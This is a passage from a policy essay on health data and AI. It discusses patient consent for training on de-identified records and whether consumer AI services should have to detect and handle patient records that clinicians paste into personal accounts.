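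This last request goes well beyond HIPAA, which lets anyone use properly de-identified data for any purpose. In support, EPIC cites a case in which Google's team removed identifying information from X-rays but missed visible jewellery, and research showing that someone can re-identify people by comparing and combining large datasets. These are good reasons to doubt that de-identification always works. It is less clear that consent is the right remedy, because a patient on the day of surgery can't judge the risk any better than the hospital can.

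Requiring patients' consent to training would also put the work on the wrong party under the least-cost test. The clinic would have to ask every patient and record the answers, while the vendor, which benefits from the training, would do very little. A ban on re-identification or a requirement to test models for memorised text before release would put the work on the company that trains them. Consent still has value that the test leaves out, because some patients object to commercial use of their records even when nobody could identify them.

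### Should consumer services have to detect patient records?

None of these proposals would do much about the resident's personal account. One possible rule would require consumer AI services to detect and delete patient records that clinicians paste in. The service can scan the text as it arrives, which the hospital can't do on a personal phone. It could build one detector for all its users, and the large companies already scan prompts for misuse. HIPAA already requires a company to act once it knows it holds PHI, but doesn't expressly require it to look for it.

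The main difficulty is telling whether a clinician, a patient or a relative sent the record. A rule that made services delete every medical record would deprive patients and relatives of a useful tool for understanding a discharge summary. A detector that looked for signs of a clinician, such as "my patient" in the prompt, would miss many clinicians and wrongly flag some relatives, such as a patient's daughter who is a nurse.

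Deletion can also hide a breach. If the service erased the summary without telling anyone, the hospital might never learn that it had to consider notifying the patient. If the service tried to tell the hospital, it would be reporting its own user, and clinicians who expected that would probably switch to services that didn't check.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. When text looked like a clinical record, the service would ask whether the user was handling it for work before sending it to the model. A user who answered yes would see a warning that no BAA covered the account and could remove the identifiers or cancel. If the user continued, the service would keep the chat out of training and human review and delete it within a few days. This would cost far less than identifying hospitals. It would alert a resident who had opened the wrong account by mistake, but it would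 not stop one determined to ignore the warning.

Companies would still have a reason to resist building detectors, because an alert could start the 30 days they have to correct a violation. A legislature that wanted detectors built could specify that an alert does not count against a company that follows the required steps.
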